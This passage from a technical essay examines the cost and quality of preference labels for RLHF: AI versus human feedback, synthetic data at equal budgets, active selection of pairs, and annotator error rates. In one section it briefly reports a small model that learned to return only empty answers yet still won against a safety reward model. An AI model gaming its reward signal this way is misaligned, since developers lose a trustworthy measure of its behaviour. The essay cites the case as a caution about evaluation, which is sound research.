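| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were too small to be statistically significant. People rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. Both feedback methods made the summaries longer, which people tend to like. After an adjustment for length, the win rates against the SFT model fell to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback, still about equal.

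The AI labels had seemed worse before this final test. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the preferred summary 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. The reward model trained on human labels had an advantage because its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. But the two kinds of reward model still produced equally popular assistants, so a developer who compared labels only by reward model accuracy would have underrated the AI labels.

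Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI price on two queries to GPT-4, each with 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens. For the human price, they applied Google Cloud's labelling rate of about $0.11 per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post with its two summaries. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work or training the annotators.

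Computing has since become much cheaper. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million input tokens, while the model that Banerjee and colleagues used for labelling in 2026 cost $0.29. At the newer rates, the same two queries would cost about $0.0006. The models are different, so the judgements are not exactly the same, but human wages have not fallen nearly as much in proportion.

The labeller does not have to be much larger than the model in training. When the small PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model did the labelling. The team also left out the reward model and had the small model rate each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The win rate over the SFT model was 74% for summaries and 66% for dialogue. This approach avoids collecting labels beforehand, but the labeller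 must run on every answer generated during training.

### Human and synthetic data for the same money

Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same number of labels. But one human label costs as much as many AI labels, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between fewer human labels and many more AI labels. In November 2026, Banerjee and colleagues published a comparison of human and synthetic data at equal cost. They used three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts.

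The human data came from the public datasets listed earlier and from a collection of Reddit comments. The team produced the synthetic data in four steps:

1. An 8-billion-weight version of Llama received the description of an invented person and wrote what that person might ask an assistant, or a post that person might publish.
2. The same model wrote two candidate answers or summaries.
3. Filters removed about half of the results, including many conversations that repeated stock phrases.
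4. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each remaining pair 32 times in random order, and the candidate with more votes became the preferred one. The team dropped ties.

They trained each base model by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO on the pairs, using low-rank updates in both stages. They therefore used each label twice, first to choose an example answer for the model to imitate and then as a preference between two answers. They repeated each run with different random samples and got curves of the same shape.

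A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30. Dividing the total computing cost by the number of pairs gave $0.0102 for a synthetic conversation pair and $0.0194 for a synthetic summary pair. The same budget therefore bought far more synthetic pairs than human comparisons.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversations | Synthetic summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
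| $400 | 307 | about 39,000 | about 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 new prompts with the preferred answers from the original human datasets. The win rate is how often gpt-oss-20b picked the trained model's answer.

Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every matched budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars for conversation and the first $100 for summaries. After that, more data helped little and sometimes did harm. Olmo's win rate on conversation fell from 87.6% at a lower budget to 79.4% at $1,000, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest watching for unfinished answers as an easy warning sign of overtraining, though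 not as proof that anything is wrong.

Training on up to 769 human-labeled pairs from HelpSteer3 barely changed the models' win rates on conversation. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen passed the best result from synthetic data, but Olmo did not. The team tested no sizes in between, so the human data may have matched the synthetic data for much less than $13,000.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with $13,000 of human data and 72% at its best with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 human pairs, a few hundred dollars' worth, then returned to 42% at 6,000 pairs and reached 53% at 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset damaged an existing skill before there was enough data to improve it. The other two models could hardly summarize before training, so they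 had little skill to damage.

### Mixtures and data from Reddit

A mixture might combine the quick gains from synthetic data with the later gains from human data. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with a budget of $13,000, spending between 95% and 99% of it on human data. Synthetic data is so cheap that even these splits include a lot of it. At 95%, the budget buys 9,500 human conversations and about 64,000 synthetic ones. At 99%, it buys 9,900 and about 13,000.

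On average, mixtures of human and AI labels did worse than the better single source in nearly every case. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, lower than with either source alone. Qwen came closest to an exception on conversation, where the better of two runs at some splits slightly exceeded the best human-only result, but the average did not. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from combining the two on the same summarization data.

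Neither team tested all the sensible ways to combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues suggested training on AI feedback first, then collecting human labels on the improved model's answers. This would keep the cheap AI labels from outnumbering the expensive human ones, and people would spend their time on mistakes that AI feedback had not corrected.

The source of the human data also mattered a lot. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit votes as a sign of preference. A comment counts as the better answer if it scored higher than an earlier comment on the same post. Training on these pairs lowered the win rates of all three models below their untrained levels. The team had already restricted the data to four question-and-answer communities, taken only one pair from each post, and required the winner to have more than twice the loser's score.

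People also upvote jokes, popular opinions and comments that appear early, and forum comments aren't written like an assistant's replies. HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines to compare assistants' answers, gave much better results. Lee and colleagues had also tried the Reddit data and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after adjusting for length. The comments in that dataset may be as much of a problem as the votes.

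### How far the comparison can be trusted

Banerjee and colleagues took their human price from Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming project, in which crowdworkers tried to make a model behave badly in conversation. That project cost at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or $1.30 to $1.55 each. Choosing between two answers is a different job. HelpSteer3's items also average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in Anthropic's dataset, so comparing them carefully probably takes longer and costs more.

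The team varied the price from $1.00 to $1.60 and found the same pattern. It would take a much larger error in the price to change the main conclusion. A budget of $1,000 would cover 10,000 human-labeled conversations only if each cost ten cents. At $2.50 each, as in the general annotator example, they would cost $25,000. At a doctor's $75, they would cost $750,000, though the experiment did not test whether the AI judge could replace a doctor.

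A more serious problem is that the human and synthetic datasets contain different answers, so the results combine the effect of who judged the answers with the effect of who wrote them. In the human summarization dataset, the answers date from 2020 or earlier, while a much more recent model wrote the synthetic ones. SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, so better-written answers would help the model regardless of who labelled them.

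This effect seems large. The team bought about 5,200 synthetic summaries for $100 and 10,000 human-labelled ones for $13,000. The 5,200 produced most of the improvement seen with synthetic data, while the 10,000 never matched the best synthetic result. Quantity alone therefore can't explain the gap. The results on conversation are further evidence. Olmo's answers beat the human-preferred answers from Anthropic's dataset 87.6% of the time, so those older answers may be poor examples to imitate.

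Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the labels, and found little difference between people and AI. Together, the two experiments suggest that much of the advantage of synthetic data in 2026 came from newer answers as well as cheaper judgements. A team could separate these two effects by paying people to label a sample of the synthetic pairs, or by having the AI judge relabel the human datasets.

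The judge in the final test was an AI, unlike the human raters in the Google study. It came from a different developer than the model that labelled the training data, but the two models could still share preferences that people don't have. Two members of the team checked 50 comparisons for each task. On conversation, the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60%. With 50 comparisons, each of these figures could easily be off by ten points.

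Length may also have affected the result for summaries. The judge's instructions required brevity, and models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. But the mixed-source models wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and still lost to the models trained on synthetic data alone.

The synthetic price excludes the cost of making the generator and the judge. Other developers had already paid for both models and for the feedback used to train them. A team can ignore that expense when it uses a published model, but not when it has to build a judge for a subject in which no existing model is reliable.

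### Where the synthetic budget went

Writing the synthetic conversations cost $15.56, and judging them cost $1,052.67, or about 98% of the total. Most of the judging cost came from collecting 32 votes per pair. On average, 91.9% of the votes for a pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would have given the same label about nine times out of ten. With one vote per pair, the whole dataset would have cost about $48 instead of $1,068.

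The extra votes may have made the remaining labels more reliable, though agreement among the votes does not show that the labels match people's preferences. In a related test, Lee and colleagues compared using one carefully generated explanation with averaging over 16 generated with more randomness. Agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% with the single explanation to as low as 72.8% with averaging, probably because the more random explanations were worse.

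The win rates levelled off after a few hundred dollars, so making the same data cheaper would not have helped much, but spending more on the answers might have. With one vote per pair, the team could have used a generator fifty times as expensive and still paid less than before. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generator might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping. They trained only open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and used an 8-billion-weight generator, so the dollar figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

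### Example answers or preference labels

A developer must also decide how to split the budget between example answers for SFT and preference labels. Examples usually cost more because someone has to write them. If an answer costs $5 and a preference label $1, an even split of $10,000 buys 1,000 answers and 5,000 labels.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found that SFT gave better results when there was little data, and that preference training became more worthwhile as the budget grew. This makes sense for a base model that still continues a request instead of answering it, because it learns less from choosing between two bad continuations than from seeing a good answer.

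Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how precisely the annotation budget has to be split between SFT and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 14 billion weights on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. For each budget, they spent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% on SFT and the rest on DPO or another form of reinforcement learning. They looked for all the splits that performed nearly as well as the best one.

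For most tasks on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, splits that scored within 10% of the best covered 55–75% of the possible range. A developer can therefore choose a split well away from the best one and still get a similar result. The acceptable range also tended to be wider for larger models, partly because they score higher and the tolerance is a percentage of the best score. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of 4 points if the best score is 40, and 8 points if it is 80.

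But a loss of 10% is as large as the performance tax that worried Leike. Fewer splits qualify with a tolerance of 5%. To find one, the team tried the five splits on a small model, took the middle of the acceptable range and applied it to a larger model from the same family. The result was still within 5% of the larger model's best score in 94.3% of cases.

The same pattern held in mathematics when the team priced example answers at two, five or ten times as much as preference labels. The acceptable range generally widened as examples became more expensive. The team left out the option of spending nothing on SFT because it consistently did worse.

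The cost estimate includes only labelling, because computing was a minor expense in the experiments. Training cost at most $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50–1.00 for a human label and about $0.001 for a cheap synthetic one. At those prices, 10,000 human labels cost at least $5,000, and training on them costs at most $3. The training figure applies to small models with low-rank updates and would not hold for a long run of reinforcement learning on hundreds of processors.

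Wang and colleagues also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were too erratic. At $75 each, 5,000 labels from doctors would cost $375,000. Many projects that rely on experts will therefore fall below that size, where the study is least informative and the choice of split may matter most. These projects are probably safer relying on the earlier finding that SFT is the better use of a small budget.

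### Sending only some pairs to people

The mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested ignored which pairs needed a person's judgement. An alternative is to have a model label the easy pairs and send the rest to annotators. *Constitutional AI* had already divided the work by subject, with AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed dividing it by uncertainty, with people labelling the items where the model's uncertainty is highest.

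The split among the 32 votes would be a simple measure of uncertainty. A pair that split 31 to 1 could keep its AI label, while one that split 17 to 15 could go to a person. For example, a developer with 10,000 pairs could send the 1,000 most divided to people.

| Who labels | General annotators at $1.30 | Doctors at $75 |
|---|---|---|
| People label all 10,000 pairs | $13,000 | $750,000 |
| AI labels all, people relabel 1,000 | about $1,400 | about $75,100 |

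These figures cover the possible saving but not the quality of the resulting model. Banerjee and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a small amount of well-chosen human data can improve on synthetic data alone.

The method also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer could vote 32 to 0 for a worse one, and no person would see the pair. A developer can look for such errors by sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the model's votes were unanimous. Checking 200 of these would cost $260 with general annotators and $15,000 with doctors. Divided votes can also be misleading, because sometimes the two answers are equally good and a doctor's $75 opinion adds very little.

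## How many labels are needed

A developer who pays doctors $75 a label could save a lot of money if 1,000 labels worked nearly as well as 10,000. Whether they do depends on which pairs of answers the doctors see and how far training has progressed at that point. When the pairs are chosen at random, each additional label helps less than the one before. Several teams have therefore used software to choose the pairs, a technique called active selection, with results ranging from a tenfold saving to none.

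### Returns from randomly chosen pairs

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a formula for the best gain in answer quality possible with M labels if the developer fixes the pairs in advance. This gain grows roughly in proportion to √(log M).

The derivation treats alignment as picking the best of a set of random answers. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. M labels carry information about at most 2M answers, so more labels let the developer choose from more answers, but the best one improves ever more slowly. Under the formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels costs ten times as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000 and improves quality by 12% less.

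To test the formula, the team used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of annotators. They trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, the formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the gain. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, and a straight line for only 57%. These are best-case gains, because the team used the 70-billion-weight model's own scores to decide how many answers to choose from. They also selected among existing answers rather than training a language model.

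*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reported a more pessimistic result, but about prompts instead of labels. The team used reinforcement learning to train a model with 9 billion weights on more than 200,000 prompts, which needed no labels, and kept the reward model fixed. Scores in mathematics and coding rose quickly and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. With more training data, a reward model kept getting better at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. The labels in that data recorded whether a solution was correct, so the finding may not carry over to matters of preference.

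More prompts can do harm. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made the trained model worse. The paper attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

### Pairs that teach little

A reward model learns almost nothing from some labels. The two answers may say the same thing in slightly different words, so that the choice between them is close to a coin toss, or the winner may be obvious. If the model already gives one answer a 95% chance of winning, the label carries about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when it gives each answer a 50% chance.

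A label can also come too late to be useful. Early in training, a reward model needs to learn that a story about a frog is better than a list of writing assignments. Once the language model always writes stories, the reward model has to distinguish a good story from a decent one, and labels on the old answers help little with that.

This last problem is built into offline collection, in which the developer gathers all the labels on the starting model's answers before improving the model. In online collection, the developer updates the model after each small batch of labels and gathers the next batch on the new model's answers. A compromise is to retrain periodically, but this means training new models from scratch each time.

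Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the value of fresh answers over three rounds of training, using labels from a reward model. In one version, the current model wrote both answers in each pair. In the other, the previous round's model wrote one and the original model wrote the other. Training on fresh pairs led to an average reward of 0.21, compared with −2.63 for the older pairs, probably because the older pairs were often too easy to judge. Win rates differed much less, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

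### Google DeepMind's method

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind combined online collection with active selection. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that had already been through SFT. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to summarization. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt.
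2. A set of 100 small reward estimators, all attached to one large network, predict how likely each answer is to win. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair on which their predictions differ most.
3. The labeller picks the better answer in each of the 64 selected pairs.
4. The new labels update the main reward model and the 100 estimators.
5. The main reward model then trains the language model on answers to these prompts and to 64 others that nobody labels.

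The estimators start with different random weights, so their predictions differ widely at first. Training on labels brings the predictions closer together for familiar kinds of answers, but they still differ where labels are scarce. The estimators add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

One of the team's example prompts is to classify a comment about getting water from lettuce, cucumbers and other foods as negative or positive. The estimators disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." A labeller's choice between the second two shows how they read a plain statement of fact, while a choice between the first two shows at most a preference in phrasing.

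Disagreement among estimators is a better guide to which pairs to label than uncertainty. Suppose all 100 estimators give "Positive." a 50% chance against "Positive sentiment." The result is as uncertain as it can be, but the estimators agree, so a label wouldn't show which of them are more accurate. Now suppose half of them give "positive" a 90% chance against "Neutral." and the other half give it 10%. The average is still 50%, but a label shows which half is closer to the truth.

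The team also had to stop the model from collapsing. In earlier forms of online RLHF, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. The training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so an answer with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to every signal. Adding 0.05, for example, would change the two signals to +0.25 and −0.15. This prevented the collapse without slowing learning.

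The method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the same win rate over the starting model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The team projects that the method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion.

### How far to trust the gain

A simulator, rather than people, labelled all of these pairs. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The team chose a simulator much larger than the Gemma model so that its preferences would be complex, as people's are. But they are still the stable preferences of a single model, which may be easier for 100 estimators to learn than the views of a changing group of annotators.

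The same simulator also judged the final models. The comparison between the two methods is fair in that respect, but a method that learns the simulator's quirks faster will also appear more efficient. Judging a model by the same signal it was trained on can be badly misleading. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small Gemma model against a safety reward model until it returned only empty answers, and that reward model still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time. The sample answers from DeepMind's model look normal, so nothing so extreme happened there. But the team reports only win rates, which would not reveal a modest loss of other skills, so it is unknown whether the saving in labels comes with a higher performance tax.

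The tenfold figure also combines the effects of two changes, collecting labels online and selecting which pairs to label. Online collection with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active selection reported gains of 2 to 5 times, on a narrower range of prompts.

The 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The team fitted this curve to the win rates of each method:

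win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. With two curves of this form, the gain also grows as a power of n. For it to grow from 10 times at 20,000 labels to 1,000 times at a million, each doubling of labels in the new method must match about a 4.5-fold increase in offline labels. That may hold within the measured range, but a billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 prompts available for training. A different curve could fit the measured points about as well and give a very different answer at a billion. I would treat the tenfold gain as a promising result in simulation and the 1,000-fold gain as a guess.

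### Large gaps or close contests

An obvious winner in a pair of answers is not always a drawback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and compared several rules for choosing which two answers an AI judge would label. The dataset produced by each rule was then used to train an 8-billion-weight Llama model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages results on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

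| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against a small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DPO worked far better with pairs that had a large gap in quality than with uncertain pairs, which did worse than random ones. This makes sense because DPO trains the language model on the answers themselves, and two similar answers give it only a weak indication of how to change. The model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for their large gaps than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models benefited less and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full set.

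The method in the last row of the table uses no labels and treats answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights as better than those from one with 0.6 billion. For DPO on common tasks, it did slightly better than any rule that required a judge, though much of its advantage came from the helpfulness test. It did much worse with two alternatives to DPO and produced a poor reward model.

These results may be consistent with DeepMind's. Asghari and colleagues selected labels to improve a reward model, and found that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. In the table, choosing the most uncertain pairs harmed DPO, while the reward model did slightly better than with random pairs, though the difference was within the margin of error.

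### Tests in which selection saved little

Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, but found almost no benefit over random pairs. They trained four models with up to 7 billion weights using online DPO, and random pairs often produced the higher win rate. For a small Qwen model trained on harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with selected ones.

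A likely reason for the difference is that the answers came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models of very different ability, so large gaps in quality were easy to find. Oh and colleagues took all the answers from the model in training, which tends to write answers of similar quality. Their rule also predicted the gap from that model's own probabilities, instead of using a separate reward model that improved with each batch.

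Selection sometimes prevented a loss of ability. In the experiments with the small Gemma model and the safety reward model, accuracy on seven standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but held steady with selected pairs. The average comes from three runs with very different results, so selection seems to have prevented an occasional collapse. Models less prone to collapse gained little from selection.

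In the original 2017 work on RLHF, researchers already used disagreement among reward models to choose which pairs to label. They found that this worsened performance on some tasks, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) note in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*.

Another way to choose pairs comes from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores because those games are the hardest to predict. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) adapts this into a method called Swiss InfoGain. For each possible pair, the method multiplies one item's chance of winning by the other's. An even contest scores 0.25 and a 90-to-10 contest scores 0.09, so the method prefers the even one. It ranked 100 items using fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while random pairs with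 a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to do better.

That sevenfold saving comes from a simulation with no language model in it. The 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair three or four times on average. In RLHF, the model keeps writing answers to new prompts, and the reward model has to judge answers that no annotator has seen. An efficient method for ranking a fixed list may be of limited help with that.

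### Evidence from human labels

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) came closest to a test with human labellers in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They hid the labels that people had already given to about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, then let an algorithm choose which ones to reveal. Choosing the pairs on which several small preference models disagreed was no better than choosing at random. Updating the models after every label would have been too slow, so the algorithm chose pairs in batches, and about 30% of the prompts in a batch were repeats.

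Melo and colleagues then added a second criterion that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. This reduced the number of labels needed by 33%. When they tested the same models on news summaries, the reduction was 68%. These are gains of about 1.5 and 3 times, well below DeepMind's figure. The 33% reduction stayed about the same with language models ten and twenty times larger.

The study measured how well a model predicts people's choices but did not go on to train an assistant. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes another selection method and also leaves open how much a better reward model improves the language model. None of these teams had people label the selected pairs while a language model was training, and apparently no published test has done so.

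Such a test might well show a smaller saving in money than in labels. In another of DeepMind's examples, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences about a presidential order on gold, and the most informative was two much longer answers with different reasoning. An annotator can judge the first pair in seconds but must read the second carefully. If selected pairs take twice as long to judge, a tenfold cut in labels reduces the wage bill only fivefold.

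### When fewer labels are worth the computing

Active selection takes more computation per label. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, it increased the time for one batch, including the training that followed, from 9 to 181 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. If the processor costs $4 an hour, the extra time costs about 19 cents per batch, much less than the price of one human label.

DeepMind has not published how much computing it used, but the description of the method allows a rough count of the answers the model has to write. The new method requires 32 answers per label, and offline RLHF requires four, including those written during reinforcement learning. To reach the same win rate, the new method needs about 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels, and offline RLHF needs about 800,000 for 200,000 labels. If the tenfold saving in labels is real, the new method may therefore need no more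 computing in total than offline RLHF.

The larger expense is probably engineering. Suppose building and testing the selection system costs $50,000. The table shows how much a label must cost for the system to pay for itself.

| Labels needed without selection | If selection saves nine tenths | If selection saves one third |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | $0.28 | $0.75 |
| 20,000 | $2.78 | $7.50 |

At one cent per AI label, the labels saved don't justify the system in any of these cases. At $1.30 per label from a general annotator, they justify it for the large project but not for the small one, and at $75 per label from a doctor, they justify it in every case. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) similarly recommends, for a related method, putting more effort into each comparison when people do the labelling and collecting more comparisons when an AI judge does.

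Online collection also takes calendar time, which Leike counted as a separate tax. At 64 labels per round, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, and training has to wait for the annotators each time. If 64 doctors work at once and each comparison takes 20 minutes, the waiting adds up to about 104 hours, or 13 eight-hour days. With only eight doctors, the waiting would take 104 days. In DeepMind's comparison, offline labelling needs ten times as many labels, but any number of doctors can work on them at once, whenever it suits them.

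## Errors, disagreement and bias in preference data

The number of labels a project needs also depends on their quality. Researchers often call preference data "noisy" or "low quality", whether the cause is random mistakes, real differences in taste or values, or systematic bias. Collecting more labels compensates only for the random mistakes.

A random mistake is one that another labeller would probably not repeat. *RE-PO* (2025) describes an example from a version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The prompt asked for a single number from 1 to 14 and no other text. The answer marked as better began with the correct number, 13, but continued with a long series of unrelated problems, many with wrong solutions.

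If one person prefers a short story about a frog and another prefers a long one, their labels differ because their tastes do, and both labels are accurate. Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of how opinion is divided, but it can't remove the disagreement.

When preference data is biased, most labellers make the same error. Suppose 65% of people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A single label is then wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong more than 99% of the time. The Reddit votes that made models worse in tests by Banerjee and colleagues probably have this problem, since more votes for a joke only make it look like a better answer.

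A small test, in which the same people judge the same pairs again a few weeks later, can help developers tell errors, disagreement and bias apart. People who change their minds made a mistake at least once, or had no real preference. People who repeat their own verdicts but contradict each other probably differ in taste. The test won't reveal a bias that everyone shares, so finding one takes an outside check, such as an expert with reference books.

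### The price of random mistakes

The cost of random mistakes follows from a simple model. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each labeller picks the wrong one with probability e, whatever the pair and whatever the other labellers do. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e + 2e²

Rearranging gives 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)², so a developer can estimate the error rate from agreement without knowing the right answers.

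Mistakes make a real pattern harder to see. Suppose answers with a worked example are better than answers without one in 60% of pairs, which is 10 points away from an even split. Mistakes go in both directions and shrink that lean to 10 × (1 − 2e) points. The chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lean half as large takes four times as many. A near-even comparison therefore needs

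1/(1 − 2e)² = 1/(2a − 1)

times as many labels as it would if nobody made mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each comparison has one correct answer and labellers err independently at the same rate, each was wrong about 16% of the time. When one option is better in 60% of comparisons, errors at that rate shrink its lead over an even split from 10 points to 6.7. It then takes about 221 comparisons to put the result two standard errors away from an even split, compared with about 100 if the labels were perfect.

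The table applies the formula to several published figures. The last row comes from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which asked 50 people recruited online to judge pairs from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and compared their choices with the existing labels.

| Who agreed | Agreement | Implied error rate | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors outside the training team | 77.3% | 13% | 1.8 times |
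| InstructGPT training contractors | 72.6% | 16% | 2.2 times |
| Anthropic's 2022 dataset | 63% | 25% | 3.8 times |
| Wu's participants and the Anthropic labels | 56.1% | 33% | 8.2 times |

The 63% figure is from Bai and colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues later described it as agreement among annotators, while Wu described it as agreement between researchers and annotators. The difference affects the price of feedback. If Wu's description is correct and the researchers were always right, the annotators were wrong 37% of the time, and a near-even comparison needs about 15 times as many labels rather than 3.8 times.

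The multiplier is also larger when one outcome is much more common than the other. If worked examples improve the answer in 90% of pairs, measuring that share to a given precision takes 4.4 times as many labels at InstructGPT's error rate as it would without errors. But such lopsided patterns need few labels in the first place.

### What agreement leaves out

The model treats all disagreement as error, which is too simple. The contractors outside the training team agreed with each other more often than the training contractors, although only the training contractors had passed OpenAI's screening test. In OpenAI's earlier summarization project, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain that, so many of the pairs of summaries were probably hard to rank.

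People agree more when there is a fact to check. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two researchers with web access judged 109 claims from AI-written biographies and agreed on 88.1% of them. An AI judge agreed with the human labels 75.7% of the time. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some error remains even when a question has a right answer, and that much of the disagreement over preferences has causes other than error. Wu cites earlier research in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons in over 30% of examples.

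Error rates also vary from pair to pair. The 72.6% agreement rate between InstructGPT's labellers could also arise if they always agreed on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the other 55%. In that case, collecting more labels on the second group would help identify which pairs to drop, but it would not establish a right answer for them.

Some choices seem nearly random. Wu asked people to explain their choices, but sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch in 91% of 200 trials. One participant, who had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" although it said Lucifer is a planet. These results suggest that many labels record a weak preference that the person soon forgets. They don't show that the original choices were random, because people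 saw only one answer when they explained their choice.

### New pairs or repeated labels

A developer with money for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times each. With an error rate of 16%, the 3,000 single labels are worth about 1,360 perfect ones. Taking the majority of three labels cuts the error rate to 7% but leaves only 1,000 labels, worth about 730 perfect ones. Under this model, repeating the labels wastes almost half the budget.

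At any error rate, labeling three pairs once each is better value than labeling one pair three times. Let e be the error rate and s = 1 − 2e. Taking the majority of three labels changes s to s(3 − s²)/2, which is at most 1.5 times as large. The value of a label depends on s², so three labels on one pair are worth at most 2.25 times as much as one but cost three times as much. OpenAI's decision to collect only one person's judgment on most InstructGPT comparisons therefore made sense for training a reward model.

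The calculation assumes that new pairs cost nothing to make. At InstructGPT's error rate, repeating labels becomes worthwhile once making a pair costs more than about 2.2 times as much as labeling it once. Suppose one doctor takes an hour to write a clinical case and another takes 20 minutes to compare two answers to it. Writing the case costs as much as three labels, so it is slightly better to have three doctors judge each case.

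Repeated labels also have uses that the model leaves out. They make verdicts on individual pairs more accurate, which a test set requires. A developer also needs some repeats to measure agreement between labellers and to identify contractors who click at random. But if labellers share a bias, neither repeating labels nor adding pairs will correct it.

### Training on wrong labels

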